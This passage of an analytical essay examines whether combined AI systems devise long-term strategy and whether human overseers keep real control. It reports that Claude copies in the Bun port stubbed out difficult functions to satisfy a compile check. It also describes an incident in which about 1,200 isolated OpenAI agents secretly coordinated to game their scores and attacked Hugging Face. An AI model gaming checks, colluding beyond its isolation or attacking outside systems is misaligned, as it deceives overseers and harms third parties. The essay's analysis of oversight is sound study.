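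These experiments work only if the system has a chance to learn about the change. An evaluator with a fixed V would keep cutting prices and look like drift, even if its developers had calculated V with the distant future in mind. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore treat the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. To test the AI parts on their own, the delivery company would have to let them keep learning but stop its programmers from adjusting them.

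The company could run the experiment cheaply in a simulation, or in a few towns where it lets customers cancel at any time. But simulated customers may not behave like real ones, and a trial in real towns would take months. Kenton and colleagues' method is guaranteed to identify all the agents correctly only under strong assumptions, such as that every agent makes the best choice in every situation. Without these assumptions, the method can wrongly identify something as an agent.

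*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical score for how goal-directed a system is. The score measures how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse goes left or right to find cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19. If it always does so, it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

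The measure may give auditors a shortcut. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if everything a system does to affect next week works through tomorrow's state, the system must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as it is towards next week. So if an auditor fully measured the company's position next month and found no sign that the company was steering it, she could rule out a plan for five years from now. The reverse doesn't follow, since a company can steer next month's position without planning beyond it.

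The delivery company would probably score highly for regional expansion, because that goal predicts its choices well, but so would a company that was only drifting. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the auditor measures. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with the measure and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations and multi-agent systems. This criticism matters less for the price experiment, because the director needs to know only whether changing the later effects of price cuts would change the company's strategy, not how goal-directed the company is in general.

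She also needs to know whether she makes any difference. The company can test this by running a second simulation that approves every plan automatically in her place. If the company's direction changes, her judgement was affecting it. If nothing changes, she may still be a real decision-maker who happened to agree with every proposal. The simulation has to run long enough to show gradual changes, because the proposing component may have learned from her past refusals which plans to avoid, and its proposals might change only slowly after she is replaced.

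The most informative approach combines the two experiments by changing the later effects of price cuts once with the director in place and once with automatic consent.

| Strategy adapts with the director | Strategy adapts with automatic consent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The director supplies the foresight |
| Yes | Yes | The AI parts can plan ahead without her |
| No | Yes | The AI parts plan ahead, but she blocks the change |
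| No | No | The company is drifting, or its evaluator can't learn |

Even if the strategy adapts in both cases, the director may still control the company's direction. To find out, the company could run a third simulation with a director who wants to stop expanding and improve service in the towns it already serves. If the simulated company then stops expanding, the director is a real decision-maker, even though the AI parts can plan ahead without her.

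## What combined AI systems have done on long tasks so far

Real combined systems have now worked on some very long tasks. The evidence that they can carry out such a task is much stronger than the evidence that they can devise a long-term strategy, but the two abilities are easy to confuse. If the delivery company's components booked the right driver for every parcel for two years, they would complete an enormous task without considering which town the company should enter next. So for each real case it helps to ask who set the goal, who made the plan, where the system kept its memory and what a person decided along the way.

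### A million steps without a mistake

Even a small error rate adds up quickly over a long task. A component that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. If a single wrong step ruins the task, even a very good component is very unlikely to complete 1,000 steps alone.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a task into single steps and has several AI agents vote on each one. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models working alone could usually solve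 the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added. The voting system made every move of the 20-disk version correctly, using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model.

For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and there is only one possible wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability

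1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

To see why, we can take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead and flip every vote, right to wrong and wrong to right. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original has k more right votes and k fewer wrong votes than the new one, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely. Every winning sequence can be paired with a losing one this way, so the same ratio gives the odds that the right answer wins.

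If p is 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong decision on one step | Chance of getting a million steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | About 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

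This reliability takes surprisingly few votes. Reaching a four-vote lead takes slightly more than four votes per step on average, and a task a hundred times as long would need a lead only about one vote larger. But the steps have to be small. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves at a time, only about 1 answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and by Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

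Voting also makes errors more likely when the agents are usually wrong. If p were 0.4, voting until one answer led by four would pick the right answer only about one time in six, and requiring a longer lead would make that even less likely.

The assumption that errors are independent is harder to satisfy. Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times, which was encouraging. But in the full puzzle, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because a model tends to produce such answers when its reasoning has gone wrong. The delivery company might not have such warning signs. If every copy of a component misread the same clause in a lease, the misreading would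 win the vote unanimously.

The researchers made all the important decisions before the run began. They set the goal, defined each step as one move, and put the winning strategy in every agent's instructions. Each agent received the current position of the disks and the previous move, then returned its own move and the new position. The system's only memory was this description of the puzzle, which each agent updated for the next.

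Meyerson and colleagues gave the models a strategy to study execution alone. They note that language models most often suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, so the models could probably have supplied it. But the puzzle is famous and has a known solution, neither of which is true of a new business. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, some agents also proposed ways to divide the problem and others voted on the proposals. The researchers call the results promising but leave open whether people or machines can divide most important problems this way.

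Even if the delivery company could divide its strategy into small questions, voting might not help answer them. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any other and someone can tell when two answers match. A vote on whether to open a depot in Ashby would identify the components' most common answer, which isn't much use if they all share a mistaken view of Ashby.

### When a separate program makes the plan

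A combined system can also have a dedicated planner, so that nobody has to put the plan in the agents' instructions. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026) advise against giving language-model agents long-horizon tasks. They recommend having a symbolic planner decide which agent to call and when. A symbolic planner is a program that searches a formal description of a problem for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal.

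In the demonstration, the planner arranges a trip and a language-model agent makes each booking. After every booking, a monitor checks whether the result still fits the plan. If an agent fails to make a booking, it tries again. If it books something that breaks the schedule, another agent updates the formal description and the planner makes a new plan.

Here an AI component makes the plan, while the booking agent does short, bounded tasks. But the plan covers only one trip, and the planner can use only what is in its problem description. A traveller who tells it where she wants to go has already made most of the choices that matter to her.

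The demonstration also shows why a good executor may need information about later steps. The best flight depends partly on when the traveller has to reach her hotel, so Daneshi and colleagues give the booking agent information about the rest of the plan. Similarly, the delivery company's letter-writing component could negotiate a better lease if it were told how long the company meant to stay in the town. In this way, people could gradually extend a component's horizon just to help it do its bounded job well.

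### Eleven days of programming

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger and messier job. Jarred Sumner used copies of Anthropic's Claude model to convert the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he describes the failures in some detail.

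He organised the work into about 50 "workflows", loops that handed out tasks to the copies. In a typical loop, one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The checking served a similar purpose to voting, which would have been awkward because two correct pieces of code rarely match word for word. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning, so they were less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes.

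Sumner set the goal and made what he calls the only two big decisions, which were to convert the whole program at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He then spent about three hours discussing the details with Claude, which wrote the conclusions into a guide. Another workflow produced a file on how long the program should keep each piece of data. These files, the code itself and lists of errors served as shared memory, so a new copy of Claude could join the work partway through.

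He tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the copies began using commands that disrupted one another's work, so he changed the instructions to forbid those commands. Later he asked the copies to get every part of the program to compile, meaning the computer would accept the code as valid. The copies replaced some of the difficult functions with empty stand-ins, which met his request without doing the work. He fixed this by telling the reviewers to reject suspicious workarounds.

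These interventions make Sumner a real decision-maker, unlike the delivery company's director, who has never done anything comparable. Sumner couldn't read all of the million or so new lines closely, but he read enough to notice when the process was going wrong, and what the copies did next depended on his response.

The task also suited AI unusually well. Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million checks and worked for both versions of the program, so the copies could find out fairly quickly whether the new code behaved like the old. By Barak and Edelman's standard, the port was a huge but short-term task, because people could judge the result without waiting years.

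Even those tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, and his team has since fixed them all. In one case, the new code used a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names the program could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit. A million checks missed that error, so a company that judges its strategy on one weekly score should expect to miss much more.

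Sumner himself made the strategic decision to move Bun to Rust. He had planned to keep the old language and adopt stricter coding rules, but decided to spend a week trying Rust. The early results are good, with lower memory use and 128 bugs fixed. It will take longer to learn whether the new code is easier to maintain, which neither the tests nor the 64 copies could have determined in 11 days.

### Whether a group does better than one agent

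The Bun port doesn't show how well a single copy of Claude would have done with the same budget. A group of agents usually uses more computation than one agent, and that alone may explain why it does better. Researchers have to control for computation before they can credit the way the agents work together.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measures the effect of how agents are organised, and controls for some of the other differences by giving single agents and groups the same tools and not retraining the models. It covers work such as financial analysis and programming, but uses only 20 problems from each of its two programming benchmarks. One extra success changes a score on those benchmarks by five percentage points, so small differences mean little.

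Groups can also do worse than single agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites research in which single agents outperformed groups with the same budget for thinking on questions that require several linked facts, such as where a company's founder was born. Splitting such a question can easily lose information between one agent and the next. The paper concludes that when agents serve users, anyone who proposes a group should have to show that it is better.

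This fits Ngo's doubts about dividing complex work, but it doesn't contradict Meyerson and colleagues. In the puzzle, the next agent can get everything it needs to know from the position of the disks. In a business, a short message may leave out a fact that would have changed the next decision. The delivery company could therefore gain a lot from using separate components to book drivers, but lose something by dividing up the decision about where to expand.

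### What METR's time horizons measure

Single models have meanwhile become able to handle much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records how long human experts need for each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 16-hour time horizon can therefore complete about half of the tasks that take an expert 16 hours, though it may finish them much faster. The time horizon doesn't measure how far ahead a model considers the consequences of its choices, since a model can complete a task without considering anything that happens afterwards.

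In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. In METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled about every seven months, but more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

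The general trend seems more reliable than the figure for any one model. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its time horizon estimate rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people would make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

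Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

AI systems may perform less well on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest. He also finds that the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer,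 but at a company someone often has to supply both.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that are closer to strategy. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is some evidence that skill at long, checkable tasks doesn't automatically bring good judgement about which tasks are worth doing. As with ten-year strategies, it is hard to train a model to choose a research direction, because a bad choice may look reasonable for months. Still, designing tests for METR is a specialised job, so people who run companies might do badly at it too.

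AI has helped with Anthropic's own research for a year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to the company's version of a standard capability index, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remain in control, and much of the benefit comes from using AI as a research assistant. METR also sees "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

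So people could keep the strategic role in at least one company while AI did a growing share of the work, as Barak and Edelman expected. But we can't tell from the finding that researchers remain in control how often they overrule a model's advice about which experiments to run.

### Agents that organised themselves

In all these cases, people had set up the AI components to work together. In July 2026, however, a large group of agents at OpenAI began cooperating even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Each agent had its own task in a test of computer-security skills, and faults in the test made some of the tasks impossible.

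METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board that one of them had set up. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had given each agent a separate task, but many of them adopted a common goal of getting passing scores on tasks they couldn't complete. The attack, which no person had asked for, grew out of that effort and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The board served as the group's memory, and its messages remained available after individual agents stopped running. The agent that founded the board, for example, passed its notes to a successor, which then organised much of the work.

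The successor gave hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR estimates that the successor issued about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and that other coordinators became more important later. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the successor. The agents also developed rules for managing what they shared, such as ways to claim a job or tell others to stop. The planning was therefore spread unevenly among the agents.

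Some agents even risked their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this, unless it had already given up on passing. METR found that agents joined in partly because they expected the research to be widely useful and partly because they tended to help their peers. It believes the group did some things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

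The cooperation was far from efficient. Agents duplicated work, sometimes came into conflict, and never found the general solution they wanted during the period METR studied. METR can't say how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after many agents had stopped running, including all the main attack coordinators METR identified. The attack had also failed to produce what the agents were looking for, so it is unclear whether the group could have continued without its coordinators.

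METR's figures are also approximate. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read the enormous records.

Even so, this is the clearest example here of a combined system making a plan that no person had supplied. Each agent had a bounded task on which OpenAI intended to score it, so the agents fit the definition of short-term components. Together they pursued a common goal, chose between several ways of reaching it and divided up the work. This counts against Drexler's view that the case for expecting many AI services to act like one agent is extremely weak.

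He could fairly reply that these agents weren't much like the services he had in mind. They were capable general models that ran for a long time and had found a way to communicate, whereas he wanted people to control what passes between components. Meyerson and colleagues similarly argue that agents with tiny tasks and little information would find it harder to collude. The incident is consistent with both arguments, but it also shows that a company can't assume its components are isolated just because it meant them to be.

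The incident lasted only days, so it provides little evidence about whether such a group could keep to a strategy for years, as the delivery company has. Unlike the company's expansion, the group's plans were in writing, so someone who found the board could have read the assignments. But one person could not have read everything as it arrived, because the agents posted an average of nearly ten messages and files a minute for five days.

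## Whether competition would push the human decision-maker out

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on her AI's advice. This is hard to dispute if she adds nothing, but a chief executive who lowers her company's results in most weeks can still be worth keeping if she very occasionally prevents a disaster. Whether competition removes her depends on who the disaster would have harmed and whether anyone can tell that she prevented it.

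### What a director's refusals are worth

Suppose the delivery company's director overrules 5 proposals in every 100 and is right in 40 per cent of those cases. The company gains 10 from each correct refusal and loses 10 from each wrong one. Over 100 proposals, it gains 20 from two correct refusals and loses 30 from three wrong ones, a net loss of 10, or 0.1 per proposal, before counting the cost of waiting for her.

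Now suppose that one proposal in 1,000 would cause a loss of 1,000, perhaps by putting exhausted drivers on the road, and that she stops half of these dangerous proposals. Stopping them saves an average of 0.5 per proposal, so her overall effect is +0.4. She would break even by catching only one dangerous proposal in ten.

But the company may not bear the whole loss. If an exhausted driver causes a crash, much of the harm falls on other people. The table assumes that the company bears all the ordinary gains and losses but only part of the rare loss.

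| Share of the rare loss that the company bears | Director's value to the company, per proposal | Director's value to everyone, per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 50% | +0.15 | +0.4 |
| 20% | 0 | +0.4 |
| 10% | −0.05 | +0.4 |

A company that bears less than a fifth of the rare loss is better off without the director, although society is better off if she stays. A company can bear that little even where the law makes it liable for the whole loss, because it can't lose more than its assets. If those are worth only 100, other people have to absorb the remaining 900. If waiting for the director costs the company another 0.1 per proposal, the share it has to bear before she is worth keeping rises from a fifth to 40 per cent.

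Even a company that would bear the whole loss might misjudge its director. With one proposal a week, a dangerous one arrives about every 19 years. After two years, the board would expect to have seen her refuse five proposals, three of them by mistake, and there is a 95 per cent chance that she would not have prevented a disaster. Of a hundred similar companies that had dismissed their directors, about ninety would have received no dangerous proposal in that time. Those ninety would look better run than the companies that kept their directors, and might be able to charge less.

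### How well people work with AI

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often the director is right when she disagrees with the AI. Psychologists and management researchers have run many experiments on this question, though mostly involving much smaller decisions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

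The average covers two kinds of case with very different results. Where people were better than the AI, the two together did 0.46 better than people alone, but where the AI was better, they did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent. People who saw the AI's answers were right 69 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to accept every answer. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

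The hotel result is close to the director's situation. A review is either genuine or fake, so whenever a participant overruled the AI, exactly one of them was right. A drop from 73 to 69 per cent would result if participants overruled the AI on a fifth of the reviews and were right in 40 per cent of those cases.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but newer systems haven't changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers experiments with generative AI and draws 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 comparisons. Both figures also rely on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers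 checked just 30 papers at each stage.

For ordinary proposals, the evidence favours Ngo. Once an AI is better than the director on average, her refusals will probably do more harm than good. But the experiments are a poor guide to her value in rare cases. They typically score average accuracy or quality over many similar items, so a participant who caught one catastrophic error would get no more credit than for spotting one more fake review. They can therefore estimate the loss of 0.1 in the calculation, but not the gain of 0.5.

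Some evidence suggests the director would do better with a narrower job. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. If she left ordinary plans alone and looked only for dangerous ones, she would avoid the loss of 0.1 and add the full 0.5. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the studies differ in many other ways, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement.

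She would also need a way to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that teams did somewhat better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results than the human or the AI could achieve alone when participants got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not.

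This is a difficulty for Barak and Edelman's adviser model, because the company may not learn for years whether it should have entered a town. In that time, the director could hear many plausible explanations without finding out which to believe.

An experiment by Tim Kanis, Justus Emanuel Mann and Jutta Stumpf-Wollersheim deals more directly with strategy. According to a summary from the Academy of Management, managers who used AI to evaluate strategic options under time pressure considered more factors, but their strategic foresight was no better. They also felt more overloaded and felt less ownership of the decision.

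### What happened to the chess teams

Chess shows that people can still add something after a machine has overtaken them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the teams of humans and engines that Barak and Edelman mention kept their advantage over engines alone for some years. The teams seem to have lost it only when the engines improved further.

The director might have a similar few years, but chess differs from business in two relevant ways. A terrible move in chess loses one game, and the loss falls on the player who made it. Anyone can also measure what a human adds in chess by playing a few hundred games with and without one. A board can't run its company for a decade a few hundred times, so it might dismiss a director who was still useful, or keep one long after she stopped being useful.

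### AI at the head of a simulated company

Researchers can repeat a decade many times in a simulation. The best-known comparison between humans and AI used a game about the car industry, which 344 people played between February and July 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o also played. Each player acted as chief executive and tried to maximise the company's market value without being fired by a virtual board.

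The AI did better than the human players on profit and market share, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), a summary of the *Harvard Business Review* article on the experiment. But it coped badly with sudden disruptions. Entrepreneur quotes Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, as saying that it "did not do well on survival" because it struggled with changes that required a new way of thinking.

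Mudassir's own firm designed the game. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, the human players were students at Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, not car executives. Still, the result resembles the director's calculation, in that the AI did better in ordinary conditions and worse in the rare conditions that ended the game.

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 language models on a simulation that business schools use for teaching. A battery company earns about 80 per cent of its revenue from an established technology and 20 per cent from a new one. Over eight simulated years, the player sets prices and divides a research budget between the two technologies. The overall score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year. Because some models had learned the standard solution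 from their training data, the researchers disguised the names and rewrote the background.

Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, scored higher than the average of 249 MBA students. More advanced models released later in 2025, including GPT-5, scored below the students. These later models made good profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on the new technology because the results would take too long to arrive.

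Part of the problem was that the virtual board fired the later models sooner, but these models showed the same bias in a version of the game without firing. When Allen and McDonald told the models to concentrate on the new technology, the later ones improved slightly, but the models that had done best before spent so much on the technology that they were soon fired.

The score partly reflects what the researchers chose to value, so it doesn't necessarily mean that these models can't plan ahead. An owner who cared only about eight years of profit might have been quite happy with GPT-5. The original instructions didn't specify which result mattered most, so the models had to decide how much present profit to give up for future growth, and the later models favoured present profit. Drexler would leave this kind of choice to a person, however good the AI's analysis. The MBA comparison is also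 loose, as Allen and McDonald acknowledge, because the students were taking a course on this kind of problem.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test, in which the AI acts as finance chief of a lending company for 132 simulated months. Each month it must choose between updating the accounts, trying to raise money and doing nothing. Money takes up to six months to arrive. If the company runs out of cash, the run ends with a score of zero.

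Only 16 per cent of the AI runs lasted the full 11 years. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned down. Two finance professionals who played the same game both survived. They scored $152.2 million on average, compared with $78.8 million for the best model. They had raised a lot of cash in the first 20 months, while it was easy to get.

This evidence for keeping a human is weaker than it looks, because it comes from only two people. They have the same years of experience as the two experts who checked the simulator's finances, so they may have been the same people and already known how the simulator worked. Some of the AI failures were also too basic to show much about strategic ability. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99 per cent of months, and the best model was one of the smallest. A better set-up, such as a monthly reminder to check the cash, might have changed the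 results considerably.

AI has done better when people judge the quality of the discussion rather than its consequences. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment where a group of AI agents and several human boards deliberated on the same business case. Evaluators rated the AI board much higher on decision quality, use of evidence and implementation plans. The human boards lost focus and overlooked data. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) found that language models could already generate and evaluate start-up strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

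Together, these studies suggest that AI is more reliable at producing a strategy that experts find convincing than at running a company through a bad year. But they all used older models than companies can use now, and the chess teams show how fast such a gap can close. The simulations also compared AI with people, whereas a company deciding whether to dismiss its director needs to compare the AI alone with the AI and the director together.

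### Forecasts over different ranges

If Barak and Edelman are right that nobody can forecast very far ahead, the director's five-year forecasts may be only as accurate as the AI's. The company could then drop hers without losing accuracy, and it would save time and money. The argument from unpredictability therefore shows that a firm with a human strategist could survive against an all-AI rival, but it doesn't give the firm a reason to employ one. That reason has to come from something other than forecasting, such as her choice of the company's goals or her ability to stop a disaster.

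Nobody can score a five-year forecast made in 2026 until 2031, when the model that made it will be obsolete. Researchers can test a model on past events instead, but they must make sure it didn't learn the answers in training. Boards will therefore have much better evidence about AI's weekly forecasts than about its five-year ones, and may be tempted to judge the five-year forecasts by the weekly ones.

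### Why a company might keep the director anyway

Liability is the most obvious reason to keep a human decision-maker. An AI can't go bankrupt or to prison, so someone else has to answer for the outcome. Poets&Quants' *Should GenAI Do Strategy?* attributes this point to the strategy researcher Felipe Csaszar, who holds that companies can't outsource accountability or the choice of goals.

Liability can make the company bear more of the rare loss, which moves it up the table towards the point where the director saves the company as much as she costs. Insurance could help even if the company is too small to pay for the loss itself. In the example, dangerous proposals cost 1 per proposal without a director and 0.5 with one, so an insurer that covered the whole loss should charge the company an extra 0.5 per proposal if it dismissed her. The company would then pay for the risk every year instead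 of seeing a loss once in two decades. However, the insurer would have to know that she really stops dangerous plans.

Liability may keep a human decision-maker employed without giving her any real say in the decisions. A company that needs someone to blame can pay her to sign whatever the AI proposes. A law requiring a human signature would have the same weakness. Customers might insist on speaking to a person about a lost parcel, but they have little reason to ask who chose the next town to serve, and couldn't easily check the answer.

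Boards' reluctance to trust AI is another obstacle, but it may be weakening. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director in October 2025. It also cites a poll in which 94 per cent of 500 chief executives believed that AI could give better advice than at least one of their board members.

Neither means handing strategy over to AI. One vote on a board of seven decides the outcome only when the other six are evenly split. The chief executives compared AI only with their weakest director, and only on advice. A company can take a great deal of advice from AI and still leave the decision with a person. It can also follow AI's advice every time without giving it any formal authority.

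In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) expect companies to give AI real authority first where they can measure its performance most easily, even if AI reasons better about something else. They separate the reasoning that a strategic task requires from a company's willingness to delegate that task. The reasoning ranges from predicting what will happen if a trend continues, through estimating the effect of a familiar action, to inventing a new way for the business to work.

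On this view, the director would lose authority over routine weekly plans first, because the company can score them by Sunday. Her authority over long-term direction should last longer because nobody can score it quickly. But the delivery company's expansion consists entirely of weekly plans, so a board that hands those plans to the AI one measurable piece at a time will also hand over the expansion without ever voting on it.

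## Oversight if a person still makes the decisions

A company that keeps its director still has to find out whether she makes decisions or just signs whatever she is given. It could test this by replacing her with automatic approval in a simulation, but that takes time and a good simulation. An easier first step is to check whether she has what anyone would need to make the decisions.

### What turns approval into a decision

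The director needs a choice of plans that would take the company in different directions, and she needs to be able to refuse them all. If the drivers have no schedule until she signs something, refusing means a week without deliveries, so she will sign almost anything. A standing fallback, such as last week's routes and no new leases, would let her refuse without stopping deliveries. Her authority to refuse also has to hold up in practice. If the board asks her to justify every refusal but never an approval, she will soon learn that approving is easier.

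She also needs reasons she understands well enough to say what would make them wrong. "Ashby scores 8.4" gives her nothing to question. She could check a claim such as "Ashby's households order twice as many parcels as Barton's" without relying on the system's own forecasts, for example by calling a depot manager or buying a market survey.

All of this takes time. If a weekly plan has 200 steps and she has an hour to read it, she can spend an average of 18 seconds on each step.

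The hardest condition to notice is the person's influence over the goal. In the earlier drift example, the evaluator added five points to the weekly score for each new customer. A director who can't change that number will get more expansion proposals next Monday, whatever she refuses today. Cutting it to zero could have more effect than a year of refusals, because the evaluator would then favour high prices in a new town from the first week, by 330 points to 200.

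A director who meets only some of these conditions may be no better off than one who meets none. For example, a director with plenty of time but no independent information would still have only the forecasts to rely on.

### A hundred approvals without a strategy

Even a careful director can approve every step of a project she would have refused as a whole. Suppose a new depot in Ashby would bring the company £40,000 in total, and opening it takes four plans, one on each of four Mondays.

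| Monday | What the plan asks for | Cost of this plan | Cost still to come, including this plan | Gain from going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A depot lease | £20,000 | £50,000 | −£10,000 |
| 2 | Drivers | £10,000 | £30,000 | +£10,000 |
| 3 | Price cuts | £15,000 | £20,000 | +£20,000 |
| 4 | Advertising | £5,000 | £5,000 | +£35,000 |

She would have turned down the first plan if it had shown the full cost, but it mentions only a lease at a fair rent, so she signs. The company can't get that money back, which makes going ahead the right choice on each of the next three Mondays. She makes all three decisions correctly, and the company still ends up in a town where it loses £10,000. Her only real chance to keep it out was in the first week, when the decision looked like a minor property matter.

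She could approve entry into eleven towns in the same way, because each new depot makes the next town cheaper to reach.

We can put a rough number on how much choosing an approval involves, using the bits from the earlier discussion of divided agency. A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If the director refuses a share q of proposals, her answer carries on average

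−q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q)

bits. At a refusal rate of 3 per cent, each refusal carries about 5.06 bits because it is so unusual, and each approval carries about 0.04. The average is 0.03 × 5.06 + 0.97 × 0.04, or about 0.19 bits. A choice among four equally likely options carries 2 bits, roughly ten times as much.

Over 104 Mondays, her approvals add up to about 20 bits of information, as much as ten choices among four options. But a 3 per cent refusal rate means only about three refusals in two years, and if those refusals concerned a rota and two prices, her decisions didn't affect the company's direction. A single choice among four strategies at the start would have carried a tenth of the information but could have mattered far more.

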